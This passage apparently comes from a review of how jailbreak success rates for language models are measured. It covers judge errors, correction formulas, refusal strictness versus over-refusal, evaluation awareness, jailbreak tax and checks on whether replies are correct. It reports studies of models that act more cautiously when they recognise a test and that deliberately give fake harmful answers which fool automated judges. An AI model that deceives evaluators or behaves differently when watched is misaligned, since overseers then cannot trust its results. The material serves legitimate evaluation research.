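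Some disagreements between judges reflect different definitions of success rather than errors. JailbreakRadar can count a reply that shows willingness and gives incomplete or fictionalised help, whereas JailMeter requires a sufficiently complete answer. A vague outline given in response to a request for a phishing email might therefore count as a success under JailbreakRadar and a failure under JailMeter, and both verdicts would be correct by their own definitions. Mu counted the "partially successful" replies in JailbreakQR as successes, but a reader worried only about complete instructions would count them as failures. Two of the four judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Aegis-Guard and Llama Guard 3, are general safety filters, so some of their apparent mistakes may occur because they detect unsafe content instead of compliance with a particular request.

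The category of Garak attacks with 97% disagreement may be another example. Its built-in rule agreed with the referee on only 2% of replies, which is far worse than guessing. Reversing its verdicts would have made it one of the most accurate judges in the study, so the rule was probably based on a different, or even opposite, definition of success.

Researchers can separate these causes with a fairly small experiment. They can run a judge again on the same saved replies to measure how much its labels vary by chance. They can also have several people label the replies using a written definition, to test whether the definition is clear enough to apply. If the people agree with one another but the judge's labels consistently differ from theirs, the judge is biased. If the people disagree, a better judge won't help until someone improves the definition.

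### What extra judges and human labels can repair

A majority vote of several judges may not be more accurate than a single judge, because their mistakes usually aren't independent. If they were, three judges that are each right 80% of the time would be right about 90% of the time by majority vote. Erez and colleagues found that a majority vote of three prompted models matched the referee 88.1% of the time, slightly less than the best of the three alone (89.3%). In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the judges were nearly unanimous on some requests and still wrong. On the replies that every other judge got wrong, the remaining judge did much worse than usual, with accuracy falling from 54% to 17% in one case.

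Disagreement between judges is more informative than agreement, because when two judges applying the same definition disagree, at least one must be wrong. Researchers can use these disagreements to decide where to spend money on better judging. When Erez and colleagues used a prompted model to replace only the few rules where it would help most, Garak's accuracy rose from 72% to 82% for an extra 15 cents per scan. Replacing all the rules cost $5.25 and was slightly less accurate than replacing only 17.

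Another option is to keep only requests that are easy to judge. *A Coin Flip for Safety* selected 41 of its 100 requests, which raised the judges' average accuracy to 70%, from a baseline that the paper gives as both 53% and 57%. It chose the requests using the same accuracy scores, so part of the gain may not carry over to new replies. The selection also narrows what the test covers. Persuasive propaganda, for example, may be harder to judge than explicit violence without being less dangerous.

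Human labels on a sample of replies allow an actual correction. *A Coin Flip for Safety* and Gao both recommend multiplying the reported rate by the judge's precision. In one case, this moved the random-variation attack known as Best-of-N from the highest success rate to the lowest. (That doesn't refute the high rates that Hughes and colleagues reported for the same attack, since they had read every flagged reply themselves.)

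Multiplying the reported rate by the judge's precision removes false alarms but doesn't correct for missed successes. The product equals TPR × a, where a is the true success rate, so it matches the true rate only if the judge misses nothing. For HarmBench's classifier in Gao's data, the product is 44%, close to the human 45%. For Qwen2.5 7B, the multiplication lowers the estimate from 8.4% to 7.9%, which is further from the true rate. Gao acknowledges this limit.

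Precision can also mislead when a request has several flagged replies. If each flagged reply has a 22% chance of being a real success, a single flagged reply is weak evidence that the model has failed. With ten, the chance of at least one real success is 92%, if the errors are independent. *A Coin Flip for Safety* therefore advises testers to collect several flagged replies per request.

A better correction also needs human labels on some of the replies that the judge did not flag. Suppose a judge flags 20% of replies, and people find real successes in 60% of a random sample of flagged replies and 3% of a random sample of unflagged ones. The true rate is then about 0.20 × 0.60 + 0.80 × 0.03 = 14.4%, compared with 12% from precision alone. Labelling unflagged replies is dull and mostly confirms refusals, which is why the researchers in Munich and Montreal skipped it, but there is no other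 way to estimate how many successes a judge misses.

Researchers can also estimate TPR and FPR from a labelled sample and put them into the formula for *a*. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes this method for language model judges in general and shows that the uncorrected rate is usually biased. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses the same relationship in reverse to convert a limit on harmful replies into a limit on flagged replies. If a developer accepts at most 5% harmful replies, and the judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5%, the limit on flagged replies is 0.05 + 0.85 × 0.05, or about 9%, before allowing for sampling error.

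That sampling error can be large. Suppose this judge flags 8% of a model's replies, and its FPR of 5% was estimated from 5 mistakes on 100 labelled failures. The corrected rate is 3.5%. But 5 mistakes in 100 are consistent with an FPR from about 2% to 11%, so the true success rate could be between zero and about 7%. Correction is less reliable for weak judges, because the formula divides by TPR − FPR. For Qwen2.5 3B in Gao's data, that difference is about 0.05, so an error of one percentage point in the reported rate would shift the corrected rate by about 19 points.

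The labelled sample also has to match the replies in the test. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's performance separately for each target model and each attack. With four models, five attacks and 200 labels per combination, that requires 4,000 labels. When attacks are repeated, Nguyen and colleagues recommend checking the whole procedure, including how it selects one reply from many, since a judge that does well on single replies may do badly on the ones it has picked itself. A check that takes less work is to have people read one flagged reply for each apparently broken request. This misses any successes that the judge missed, but it gives a lower bound that doesn't depend on the judge's false positive rate.

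All of this assumes that the human labels are correct. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that if people mislabel some replies, the estimated TPR and FPR measure the judge's agreement with those people rather than its accuracy. Researchers can correct for this too if they know how often people err and the human and automated mistakes are independent, but independence is doubtful here. Gao found that harmless-sounding text around a harmful reply reversed the verdicts of prompted judges in 57% to 100% of cases and sometimes misled a human annotator as well.

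Correcting a judge's errors cannot change the definition the labellers used. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, labellers rated whether the model was trying to comply, and counted malicious code as harmful even if it would not run. A judge that matched those labels perfectly would accurately measure how often the model tried to comply, but not how often its code worked.

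## What success rates correlate with

Researchers can check labels by hand to see whether a judge applied its definition correctly. They can test whether the resulting score measures robustness by comparing it with other scores for the same models. Tests of the same construct should rank models similarly, and psychologists call this agreement convergent evidence. Tests of different constructs should rank them differently, and this difference is discriminant evidence. If a jailbreak success rate ranked models exactly as a maths exam does, it would probably be measuring ability.

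In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske pointed out that two tests may agree because they share a method. Two questionnaires, for example, may both pick up some people's habit of saying yes to everything. Agreement between tests that use different methods is therefore better evidence that they measure the same construct.

### Refusal strictness

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, sent 5,255 items from eight safety benchmarks to as many as 192 models. They described each model's chance of passing an item with the formula that the Stanford AIMS Lab chapter applies to attacks, 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))), where θ is the model's ability on one benchmark, b is the item's difficulty, and a is again how sharply the item separates models. A model passes by doing what the benchmark rewards, which is refusing on HarmBench and answering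 harmless requests that look harmful on OR-Bench-Hard.

Each model got a separate θ for each benchmark. The researchers then used factor analysis to look for a few underlying traits that could explain the correlations among these scores. For the 134 models with complete data, one factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69%, and three 77%. Some statistical checks supported two factors and others three, but none supported only one. A single safety score for these models would leave out more than half of the variation between them.

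Fonseca Rivera and colleagues call the main factor refusal strictness. Scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlate at 0.89, and both correlate negatively with scores on OR-Bench-Hard (−0.67 to −0.77). Models that refuse harmful requests more often therefore also tend to refuse harmless ones more often.

A developer can lower a success rate by making a model stricter, without making it any better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Suppose a model gives each request a danger score and refuses those above a cut-off. Scores for each kind of request follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, averaging 2 for harmful requests and 0 for harmless but suspicious ones. With the cut-off at 1, the model answers 16% of the harmful requests (the success rate) and refuses 16% of the harmless ones. Lowering the cut-off to 0 reduces the success rate to 2.3% but raises the share of harmless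 requests refused to 50%.

The stricter model does give attackers less help, which is a real reduction in risk, but it is also less useful to ordinary users. The lower rate is misleading as evidence that the developer has taught the model to recognise harm. A correlation of −0.7 leaves about half of the variation unexplained, so the trade-off is not fixed, and some models do better than others on both measures. Readers can see this only if testers report the two rates separately, because they partly cancel out in an average.

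The models received the requests from HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and most of the other sets in their original wording, with no attack added, so the correlation of 0.89 is between two baselines. *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (Galisai, Cifani and colleagues, 2026) is the exception. It rewrites harmful requests, and the rewritten versions succeeded about 55% of the time, compared with 3.84% for the originals. Scores on this set also belong to the refusal-strictness factor, which is some evidence that models that are stricter with plain requests also resist disguised ones better. But individual models can depart from this pattern completely, as Kimi K3.1 Pro did in FAR.AI's test.

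### Agreement that comes from the scoring

A larger comparison found much less agreement. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, grouped the benchmarks by the concept each is meant to measure, and compared the resulting model rankings. Benchmarks for reasoning or knowledge mostly gave similar rankings, but correlations among refusal benchmarks were often weak, and some were close to zero or negative.

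Much of the disagreement seems to come from how the benchmarks score answers. The multiple-choice version of one refusal benchmark produced rankings closer to those of other multiple-choice tests than to those of refusal tests with written answers. Desai and colleagues tried to predict how strongly any two reasoning, comprehension or refusal benchmarks would correlate. Having the same kind of scoring, meaning that both used a language-model judge or neither did, was a strong predictor (a coefficient of 0.53). After they accounted for scoring, measuring the same concept had no positive effect (−0.06). When they divided scoring into three formats instead, concept did matter, but only half as much as format.

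HarmBench and SORRY-Bench both use written answers and language-model judges, so their correlation of 0.89 may partly reflect these shared methods, a problem Campbell and Fiske warned about. The three factors that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found also correspond to three kinds of scoring. All four benchmarks in the refusal-strictness factor use language-model judges, and the two in the truthfulness factor use smaller trained scoring models. The third factor, which the researchers call contextual harm, consists of AdvBench and a set of health questions, the only two benchmarks scored by matching phrases. AdvBench's blunt requests have little in common with health questions, so the shared scoring method explains this factor at least as well as a shared construct does. Rescoring all the harmful-request and over-refusal replies with a single judge would help determine how much the factors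 depend on the scoring method.

The opposition between refusal and over-refusal is better supported. Desai and colleagues also found it with a different selection of models and benchmarks, and it was the clearest separation between any two concepts in their item-level data. However, a judge that labels too many responses as refusals would exaggerate the opposition by raising scores on harmful requests and lowering them on harmless ones.

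Correlations are also hard to interpret when nearly every model does well. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) report that 67 of 77 models gave safe replies more than 95% of the time on one set of hostile conversations. Safety scores of 95.7% and 99.9% look almost equal, but a model with the first score fails 43 times as often as a model with the second. Spagliardi and colleagues consider it "ill-posed" to validate one safety benchmark against another, because the benchmarks target different harms. This is a good objection to treating safety as one construct, but it is weaker when both tests count compliance with harmful requests and are meant to measure the same thing.

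### Is it just capability?

In 2024, the main worry about discriminant evidence was that safety scores might only reflect how capable a model was. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) gave each of several dozen models a capability score, based on the pattern that best summarised its results on knowledge and reasoning tests. They correlated that score with safety benchmark scores, reversing some so that higher always meant safer. For chat models, the correlation was 82.2% for ETHICS, a test of moral knowledge, and 81.2% for TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. Capability tests correlated with one another at only 67.5% on average. A company could therefore raise these safety scores by training a larger model and advertise the result as progress on safety, which is what the title refers to. For sycophancy, the tendency to repeat a user's opinion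 back, the correlation was −66.8%, so more capable models tended to be more sycophantic.

Jailbreak tests were among the exceptions. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reused the data for nine measures it calls "safetywashing-proof", including three jailbreak tests based on different attacks. Many of the nine hardly correlated with one another, but the three jailbreak tests clearly did. This is better convergent evidence than the agreement between HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, because here the models were attacked, and in different ways.

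Later studies mostly agree that jailbreak resistance does not simply reflect capability. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests how readily models behave unsafely when they act as agents, found a correlation of about 0.10 between capability and safety. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared jailbreak resistance with scores on two knowledge exams and found a correlation of +0.08 across 21 models from 2024 and 2025, and +0.34 across an expanded group of 41. The interval for the second figure is +0.03 to +0.60, and the difference between the two correlations could be due to chance.

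A low correlation with capability is desirable in a measure of safeguards but not in a measure of danger. Anyone using a jailbreak success rate to judge danger therefore needs to measure the model's capabilities separately.

### From chat to agents

Wang and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether a developer choosing a model to act as an agent, carrying out tasks with software tools, could rely on a single safety benchmark. They ran four such benchmarks on up to 22 models. One of them, AgentHarm, measures how much of each harmful multi-step task an agent completes. They also sent the models 50 forbidden requests using three published jailbreak templates. After they adjusted for scores on the knowledge exams, safety on AgentHarm correlated with jailbreak safety at +0.72 across 19 models.

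This is encouraging for jailbreak tests, since it links what a model writes in a chat to what it does with tools. The correlation doesn't seem to come from general strictness, because AgentHarm scores had almost no correlation with willingness to answer harmless requests (+0.01 across 17 models). But the 95% interval for the main result runs from +0.17 to +0.97, so the link could be weak or nearly perfect. The 19 models came from only eight organisations, and models from the same developer tend to be similar. Two further models had no usable AgentHarm result. When Wang and colleagues assumed that both were very safe agents, the correlation fell to +0.46 and its interval included zero.

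Both tests count compliance with harmful requests and use judges from OpenAI, so some agreement between their scores was to be expected whether or not they reflect real-world risk. AgentHarm treats a failed attempt as safe, so an incompetent agent can score as well as one that refuses. Scores on the other two benchmarks with enough data, which test resistance to hidden instructions and recognition of unsafe behaviour in records of past agents, had no clear link to jailbreak safety. A low jailbreak success rate may therefore give some indication of whether an agent will carry out a harmful order, but it is a poor guide to whether outsiders can hijack the agent.

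Many jailbreak papers test seven or fewer models, and Wang and colleagues show that correlations from samples this small can be misleading. With their first seven models, AgentHarm safety and the ability to recognise harmless records correlated at −0.64, which looked like a trade-off. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When they drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in absolute value.

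### Safer under attack than without one

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* compares each model's replies with and without jailbreaks, because a comparison between models can't separate an attack's effect from the models' other differences. MLCommons sent 264 harmful requests, 24 in each of 11 categories, to eight open-weight models, first in plain wording and then under known jailbreaks. The share of unsafe replies rose from 11.08% with plain wording to 18.65% under jailbreaks, an average resilience gap of 7.57 percentage points.

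The attacks raised the rate of unsafe responses most on topics where that rate was lowest for plainly worded requests. For plain requests, the rate ranged from 1.56% for violent crime to 20.31% for sexual content. Under attack, it ranged from 14.78% to 22.66% across categories. The rank correlation between the plain and attacked rates is about 0.5, but with only 11 categories this could be due to chance. A topic's plain rate is therefore an uncertain guide to its rate under attack.

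The gap averaged about 21 points for the three smaller models. But three of the five large ones, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, gave fewer unsafe replies under attack than without it. They might have failed to understand the disguised request, recognised that it was harmful, or refused because the prompt looked like a jailbreak. MLCommons' results can't distinguish these explanations, but testing the models on harmless requests in the same disguises would help.

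| Explanation | Likely reply to a harmless request in the same disguise | Likely result with a new attack |
|---|---|---|
| The model recognises the harmful request | A normal answer | The protection has a good chance of carrying over |
| The model doesn't understand the prompt | A confused or irrelevant answer | An attack that the model can follow may work |
| The model refuses anything that looks like a jailbreak | A refusal | An unfamiliar form may work |

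MLCommons says it may test separately in future work for refusals triggered by the form of an attack. It suggests that such refusals may inconvenience ordinary users only slightly, which seems right for forms that few people would use innocently. These refusals do protect against the attacks in circulation, but a test built from those attacks will overstate how well the model resists new ones.

Failure to understand could also hide a link between success rates and capability. A weak model can't decode a heavily disguised request, a more capable one decodes it and complies, and an even more capable one may decode it and refuse. The success rate would then rise and then fall as capability increased, so the correlation could be near zero even if capability strongly affected success.

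Some of the negative gaps may reflect how the rates were measured more than how the models behave. Each model received 264 plain requests, so a rate of 11% has a margin of error of about four points from chance alone. MLCommons also kept only requests for which its automated evaluator had flagged replies from at least two of 12 models as unsafe. Requests whose safe replies the evaluator tends to flag were therefore likely to stay in the set and inflate the baseline. The evaluator may also miss harmful replies to attacks when those replies are themselves in code, which would make the attacked rate too low.

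The evaluator's errors also make the average gap uncertain. On 859 replies that people had labelled, it flagged 37.9% of the safe ones as unsafe and missed 16.4% of the unsafe ones. Those error rates can't hold for the whole benchmark, because an evaluator that flagged 37.9% of safe replies would report at least that share of all replies as unsafe, and the reported rates are 11% and 19%. Its error rates on the benchmark are therefore unknown. If they were the same with and without attacks, the true gap is larger than 7.57 points, because such errors shrink differences. But if the evaluator wrongly flagged about eight percentage points more of the safe replies under attack, the whole average gap could be an artefact. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* describes attacked replies as harder to judge and advises against reading the absolute rates as precise.

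Even an accurate negative gap would be weak evidence that a model is hard to break, because MLCommons averages over many known attacks and an attacker needs only the best one. Kimi K2.6 had a negative gap in the MLCommons test, while its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a gap of up to 99 points in FAR.AI's test. The results are for different models, so they don't contradict each other, but the choice of attacks could easily explain much of the contrast.

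### If a model recognises the test

A model that can tell when it is being tested might be more cautious than usual. The measured jailbreak success rate would then be lower than in real use, and safety benchmarks would agree with one another because the same extra caution distorts them all.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues imitated this by telling models that they were under evaluation and should be as cautious as possible. When they applied this instruction to every HarmBench request, the typical model's θ rose by 1.69. For an item with a = 1, that increase would raise the chance of refusal from 50% to 84%.

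One way to detect such behaviour is to look for odd patterns, such as a model passing hard items but failing easy ones. With the threshold set to wrongly flag 10% of normal models, this check caught at least 90% of cases in which models were cautious on only some requests. It caught just 35% of cases in which models were cautious on all requests, because uniform caution looks the same as ordinary strictness. Comparing a model's θ with its earlier value caught 84% of these uniform cases, and the two checks together caught at least 94% of each kind.

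Because these models were instructed to be cautious, the experiment shows how caution would change the scores, but not how often models become cautious on their own. A model trained to hide the change might also be harder to detect. The comparison with an earlier θ works only if the earlier value came from normal behaviour. If a model has recognised every test since its release, its θ values will look consistent.

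## Answers that comply but are wrong or useless

A model that becomes more cautious can answer and get the essential part wrong instead of refusing, and many judges would record that reply as a successful attack. A reply is useful to an attacker only if it looks helpful (on topic, detailed and coherent) and is correct and complete enough to act on. Anyone can judge how helpful a reply looks by reading it, but checking whether it is correct takes outside knowledge or a test of the instructions.

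Counting answers that comply but don't work as successes can reverse a comparison between models. Suppose that under attack, model A gives helpful-looking answers to 80% of harmful requests and model B to 20%, but only 10% of A's helpful-looking answers would work, compared with 60% of B's. A's success rate is four times as high as B's, yet A gives working answers to 8% of requests and B to 12%.

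### Empty jailbreaks

*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* began with a failed attempt to reproduce an earlier result. Another team had reported that translating requests into Scots Gaelic succeeded against GPT-4 43% of the time, and had printed the opening lines of what looked like bomb-making instructions. When Souly and colleagues generated the full replies again, they found instructions to make a plan, gather materials, build the device and test it, but nothing useful about explosives.

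Their judge asks a language model three questions about each reply. Does it refuse (r = 1 if so, 0 if not)? How specific is it, from 1 to 5 (s)? How convincing is it, from 1 to 5 (c)? In the form that Nguyen and colleagues write out, the score is

score = (1 − r) × (s + c − 2) / 8

A reply that doesn't refuse and gets 4 for specificity and 3 for convincingness scores (4 + 3 − 2)/8 = 0.625. A refusal scores 0, and so does a reply with the lowest marks on both scales.

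None of the three questions covers whether the reply is true. The judge must mention any errors in the reply as part of its reasoning, but must also give the higher mark when unsure. Souly and colleagues began with ten qualities, including "useful", and kept the two that best predicted their own scores on a small set of requests. They also chose requests whose answers a person with internet access could verify, so a judge could have compared each reply with a reference answer.

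To test the StrongREJECT judge, five paid labellers rated 1,361 replies from four models under 17 jailbreaks, and their median rating was taken as the truth. On a scale from 0 to 1, checking for refusal phrases overrated the replies by 0.48 on average, and a GPT-4 judge from earlier work overrated them by 0.21. StrongREJECT and HarmBench's classifier were both within about 0.01 of the human ratings on average. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the refusal-phrase method tended to rank the jailbreaks in the wrong order (a rank correlation of −0.39 with the human ranking, compared with +0.85 for StrongREJECT).

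Much of StrongREJECT's advantage came from recognising worthless replies. Judging from the published errors, human labellers gave about three quarters of the replies a zero. On the rest, StrongREJECT's average error was 0.20, hardly better than the GPT-4 judge's 0.21. The labellers came from a general labelling company, so a convincing but false answer could have misled them as easily as it misled the judge.

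Because older judges scored answers generously, Souly and colleagues suspected that jailbreaks make a model's answers worse. They applied 37 jailbreaks to Dolphin, a model whose developers had removed its safety training. Dolphin already answers harmful requests, so any drop in its score must come from worse answers. The jailbreaks that most often stopped other models from refusing tended to lower Dolphin's scores. They also tended to lower GPT-4o's marks on harmless exam questions, so jailbreaks can make answers less accurate as well as less convincing.

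An attacker can partly avoid this loss by choosing the jailbreak well. Only two of the 37 jailbreaks averaged more than 0.5 on GPT-4o, but taking the best one for each request gave an average of 0.95. That figure is probably too high, because the highest of 37 scores is often for an answer that the judge scored too high.

Jailbreaks also add clutter, such as a story or a role, which can distort a judge's score. *JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes this objection to StrongREJECT. The JailMeter judge removes the clutter before giving a verdict, but it would still count a complete and fluent set of false instructions as a successful jailbreak.

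### False on purpose

Some false answers are deliberate. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (Panfilov, Kortukov et al., 2026) describes models that respond to harmful requests with text that sounds dangerous but contains subtle errors or is otherwise harmless in practice.

A deliberate error can look the same as an honest mistake, so the researchers made each model choose explicitly. According to Paper Notes' summary of the study, they told each model that it could not be honest, helpful and harmless all at once, and showed it an example of giving up each. The model then had to reason about the options, pick one and write its reply. They tested more than 80 models on *ClearHarm* (Hollinsworth, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025), a set of questions designed to be unambiguously harmful, on subjects such as chemical and biological weapons.

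Many leading models gave deliberately false answers. Grok 3 rarely did so, but Grok 3 mini and Grok 4 often did. More capable models were not clearly more likely to do it (the correlation was 0.21 across 41 models, which could be due to chance). Panfilov and colleagues found no apparent cause, so a tester can't predict from a model's family or ability whether its answers will be deliberately false.

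In a second experiment, the researchers told models to write fake harmful answers and gave the results to eight judges, including HarmBench's classifier and StrongREJECT. All eight accepted fakes as real, and fakes from more capable models passed more often. Llama Guard accepted the fewest, but only because it also misses many answers that really are harmful.

These experiments don't measure how many published successes are fake, because the first prompt offered dishonesty as an option and the second demanded it, and an ordinary jailbreak does neither. But if a model does fake compliance in response to ordinary jailbreaks, its success rate will be too high as a measure of the help it gives, and the problem will be harder to notice in stronger models.

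Fake answers are easier to detect from a model's internal activations than from its replies. Panfilov and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that take these activations as input, to tell honest from dishonest output. The probes flagged more than 99% of the fake answers on three open-weight models and fewer than 5% of replies to ordinary harmless requests, according to Paper Notes. Developers can use this method on their own models, but it isn't available to outside testers who have only a chat window.

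Fake answers can also mislead attackers who rely on automated judges. When the researchers instructed an open-weight model to give fake answers, a jailbreak search program settled on prompts that HarmBench's classifier scored as successes. The probe identified 96% of the resulting answers as fake. A developer might welcome this because it misleads attackers, but a tester using the same search would report that the model had failed.

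### Checking whether the instructions would work

BabyBLUE was an early attempt to test jailbreak replies for correctness. Mei, Liu and colleagues introduced the benchmark in *"Not Aligned" is Not "Malicious"* (2024), where they noted that many apparent jailbreaks were hallucinations. Some replies argued against the request, while others drifted to another topic, got the facts wrong or were incoherent. In one example, AdvBench's refusal-phrase check counted a reply as a success even though it gave a confident but wrong figure for a hazardous procedure.

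BabyBLUE checks whether a reply complies, then whether it is coherent and relevant, and finally whether it works. It runs code in a sandbox and compares chemistry and biology answers with experts' notes. Where no notes exist, it relies on what another language model learned in training, which is a weak check on the specialist questions where errors are hardest to spot.

Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026) developed a more elaborate check, called SEAV, in *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*. A language model first extracts the steps in a reply word for word. It then uses web search to check whether each step is factually correct and relevant to the harmful goal.

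If the reply is a procedure, SEAV next checks the order of its steps. It shuffles them so that the model can't simply accept the original sequence, and the model works out which steps must come before others. The model then compares those requirements with the order in the reply. Finally, it weighs all the evidence and gives a score from 0 to 1 for how likely someone would be to succeed by following the instructions. The score is a judgement, not an average, so one wrong step can make it low if everything else depends on that step.

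SEAV counts an answer that scores above 0.25 as a successful jailbreak. Its instructions describe a score of 0.50 as partial guidance that would not reliably succeed, so even SEAV counts some answers as successful that would probably fail if someone followed them exactly.

Wu and colleagues tested SEAV alongside five other judges, all running on Gemini 3 Flash. Each judge assessed 154 answers in which models had chosen to give up honesty, taken from the strategic dishonesty experiment, and 262 replies from JailbreakQR that a person had labelled as clear successes or failures.

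| Judge | Share of the 154 answers flagged as successes | Accuracy on the 262 labelled replies |
|---|---|---|
| Plain model judge | 57.8% | 87.0% |
| Plain model judge with web search | 57.1% | 86.3% |
| StrongREJECT | 95.5% | 92.0% |
| JADES | 79.2% | 81.3% |
| JADES with fact-checking | 81.8% | 84.0% |
| SEAV | 42.2% | 91.6% |

StrongREJECT was the most accurate judge on the labelled replies, but it also flagged the most answers in the dishonest set. This fits its scoring method, which gives higher scores to detailed answers. In a later check, 85.7% of the 154 answers had enough specific detail for someone to follow, compared with 44.6% of the labelled replies. The cut-off may also have contributed. Wu and colleagues counted any StrongREJECT score above 0.25 as a success, so marks of 2 and 3 out of 5 were enough, whereas Nguyen and colleagues required a score above 0.5.

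Adding only web search to the plain judge made almost no difference. SEAV's lower figure therefore probably comes from checking the steps one at a time, though its instructions and scoring also differ from the plain judge's. One possible reason a single overall verdict does worse is that language models acting as judges fixate on patterns of toxic language, which is how Wu and colleagues summarise the finding of *Confusion is the Final Barrier* (Yan et al., 2025).

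The 42.2% is not a true error rate, because nobody checked whether each of the 154 answers was false. The researchers assumed they were because the models had chosen the dishonest option. A model, especially a weaker one, could choose that option and still fail to spoil the instructions. Panfilov and colleagues found that more capable models were better at spoiling them. If 30 of the answers would work, a perfect judge would flag those 30, and the test would count them as mistakes, giving the judge a 19% error rate.

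SEAV's result also depends heavily on the underlying model. With GLM-5 in place of Gemini, SEAV flagged only 18.2% of the 154 answers. Wu and colleagues describe their results as stable across the models they tested, which is fair for the labelled replies but not for these 154.

They then applied SEAV to multi-step replies that four existing datasets had labelled as successes. It rejected 26 of 51 from JailbreakBench (51.0%), 17 of 49 from WildGuardMix (34.7%), 15 of 68 from GPTFuzz (22.1%) and none of 77 from JailbreakQR. In total, it rejected 58 of 245, or about 24%. The samples are small, so the JailbreakBench figure has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

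All three human annotators called each of those JailbreakBench replies a success. Either people who knew the definition of a jailbreak missed errors in half of the replies, or SEAV rejected some that would work. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody settled these disagreements independently. In a separate audit of 63 replies, a majority of annotators agreed with SEAV's final score in 62 cases, but they checked the score against the evidence SEAV had gathered, so a score that followed from wrong evidence would still pass.

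SEAV has a bias that matters more for danger than for everyday misuse. Under its instructions, a claim counts as unsupported if the search finds no evidence for it. A model that gave an attacker correct information unavailable online would therefore tend to score lower than one that repeated a well-known web page, although the first answer adds more to what the attacker could already find.

SEAV can also pass replies that are too vague to be useful, because it mainly checks what a reply contains and can miss what the reply leaves out. In a small spot check, it passed instructions as vague as "drill a hole". SEAV costs about $200 and takes about nine hours per thousand replies, so it is too expensive and slow to run on every reply in a large test, but a team could run it only on replies that a cheaper judge has flagged.

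### When a wrong answer still matters

A skilled attacker may need only part of an answer. Suppose a procedure has ten steps, and each is correct with probability 0.9. The chance that all ten are correct is 0.9^10, or 35%. If the user can find and fix a wrong step with probability f, and errors and fixes are independent, the chance of ending up with a working procedure is

(1 − 0.1 × (1 − f))^10

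A novice who can fix 20% of the errors (f = 0.2) succeeds 43% of the time, and an expert who can fix 80% (f = 0.8) succeeds 82% of the time. The same reply is therefore more dangerous when the expert uses it, and a judge that requires every step to be correct would understate how much it helps. But an expert who can fix most errors may also have needed less help.

Mei and colleagues allow for code that is only partly helpful. If a program contains syntax errors, BabyBLUE compares it with an expert's version to see whether it could still substantially help an attacker. It doesn't make this comparison for a program with valid syntax that fails to do what the attacker wanted, even though such a program may be closer to working.

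A persistent user can also turn a wrong answer into a useful one by pasting in an error message, asking again, or having another model check the answer. Wu and colleagues judge one reply at a time and have not tested what someone could assemble from several. They note that attackers could use an evaluator like SEAV themselves, and it is affordable at about 20 cents a reply. Retrying and checking help most with errors that a search or a quick test would expose. Deliberately falsified answers are harder to correct this way, because the model may justify the false step when the user asks about it.

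Requiring correctness makes little sense for some harms. A phishing email or a piece of propaganda has to be convincing but doesn't have to be true. These requests are quite well suited to StrongREJECT's question about how convincing a reply is. Wu and colleagues report that 94.7% of the requests they classified sought workable instructions, but they had first kept only requests whose answers contained a sequence of steps, about 40% of their sample. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how often correctness matters across whole benchmarks.

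Finally, many developers would count any failure to refuse as a breach of policy, whatever the reply contains. Wu and colleagues suggest doing so for requests such as synthesis routes for weapons of mass destruction, where a model should not engage at all. This is a reasonable measure of whether refusal training worked. It also avoids relying on the model's lack of knowledge, since the next version may comply just as readily and answer correctly.

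Deliberately false answers don't fit either standard neatly. The model has withheld the dangerous help, but it has not refused, and the developer may not have intended it to deceive anyone. False instructions for a hazardous procedure could also injure the person who follows them or a bystander. If the model mistakes a harmless question for a malicious one, an honest user gets a false answer with no warning, whereas after a refusal they would at least have known to look elsewhere.

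## How much capability a jailbreak costs the model

A jailbreak can make a model's answers worse even when the model complies fully and falsifies nothing. The model may have to decode a disguised request, keep up a role or write in an odd format while it works on the attacker's question. Researchers call the share of normal task performance lost this way the jailbreak tax. If the tax were the same for every model and attack, a reader could fairly estimate how much usable help an attacker receives by taking a fixed percentage off any success rate.

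### Harmless questions as stand-ins

The direct way to measure how much a jailbreak reduces a model's capability would be to ask the model dangerous questions with and without the jailbreak and grade both sets of answers. But grading requires specialists, and nobody can safely test thousands of weapons recipes. If the model refuses the plain requests, there are also no ordinary answers to compare with the jailbroken ones. Souly and colleagues avoided refusals by using a model without safety training, but they still used a language model to grade its harmful answers.

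In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) made models refuse harmless questions, which gave jailbreaks something to overcome. The questions had known answers, so a program could mark the results. They used 1,000 school maths problems from the GSM8K dataset, harder competition problems from MATH, and 1,000 multiple-choice biosecurity questions from WMDP, a dataset meant to stand in for dangerous knowledge.

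The researchers induced refusal in three ways. First, they used a system prompt that forbade the topic and that the attacker could not delete. Llama 3.1 70B then refused 99.6% of the maths problems, but the smaller 8B model refused only 69.5%. Second, they trained the 8B and 70B models on examples of refusals, after which each refused about 95%. Third, for Claude 3.5 Haiku, they relied on its existing refusal training and used GPT-4o to reword the maths problems to be about bombs or drug trafficking. Haiku refused 92.8% of these. Strange wording could cause errors even without a jailbreak, so the researchers also made a version about unicorns and magic potions, and kept only the problems whose unicorn version the model had solved.

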